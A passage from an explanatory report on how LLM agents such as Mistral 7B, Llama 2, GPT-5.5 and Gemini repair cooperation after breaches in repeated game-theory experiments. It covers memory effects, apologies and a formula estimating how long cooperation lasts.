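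Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about future benefits, all taken from the public goods game. After this training, its cooperation with 80 rounds visible rose to at least 96 percent in all four games. But 98 percent of the examples with this style of reasoning ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever had happened. Because the model played against copies of itself, the experiment could not test whether it would resist a cheat.

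Other studies found different effects of memory. In *CoopEval*, the length of the visible history made little difference when agents kept the same partners. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that the older model Llama 2 kept defecting when it could see only ten rounds, but returned to full cooperation after about 50 rounds when it could see the whole history. The researchers attributed this return to a bias towards cooperation. Two other models behaved the same regardless of memory length.

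A record of past cooperation can also help the violator. Ufeoshi and colleagues gave some agents a history of one earlier round. Among cases where a Mistral agent apologised after its partner had cheated it, all 30 without this history ended in mutual defection, while 103 of the 480 with it ended in mutual cooperation. In almost all of those 103, both agents had cooperated in the earlier round.

### How much recovery does a long relationship need?

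A single decision after a breach does not show how long a relationship will last, but it can provide a rough estimate. Suppose that two agents repair each violation with probability r, and that cooperation ends for good the first time they fail. In the notation used earlier, cooperation then lasts on average

1/(1 − ω[Ω + (1 − Ω)r]) rounds.

| Share of violations repaired | 10 potential rounds, 10% error rate | 100 potential rounds, 1% error rate |
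|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7 | 34 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 39 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 50 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 84 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

Claude Opus 4.8 after a payment and Gemini 3.1 Pro without one both repaired cooperation in about 20 percent of cases. A rate that low preserves little more cooperation than a rule that ends the interaction after one violation. The perfect repair rates are uncertain because they come from few cases. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 29 of 29 cases, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 90 percent. Gemini succeeded in 8 of 8, and its true rate could be below 70 percent.

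These rates may not apply to other partners or newer models either. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested agents only against copies of themselves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. It also pairs each model with the same 13 fixed strategies, including grim trigger and generous tit-for-tat. Adding accidents and binding payments to such a test would give a better estimate of r.

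The calculation also assumes that every violation is equally easy to repair. At an error rate of 10 percent, many violations would come close together. If agents treat broken agreements as Chen's models treated wrong answers, the second of two adjacent violations would be harder to repair. A growing record of defections, like the one that made many of Liu and colleagues' agents stop cooperating, could lower the repair rate further.
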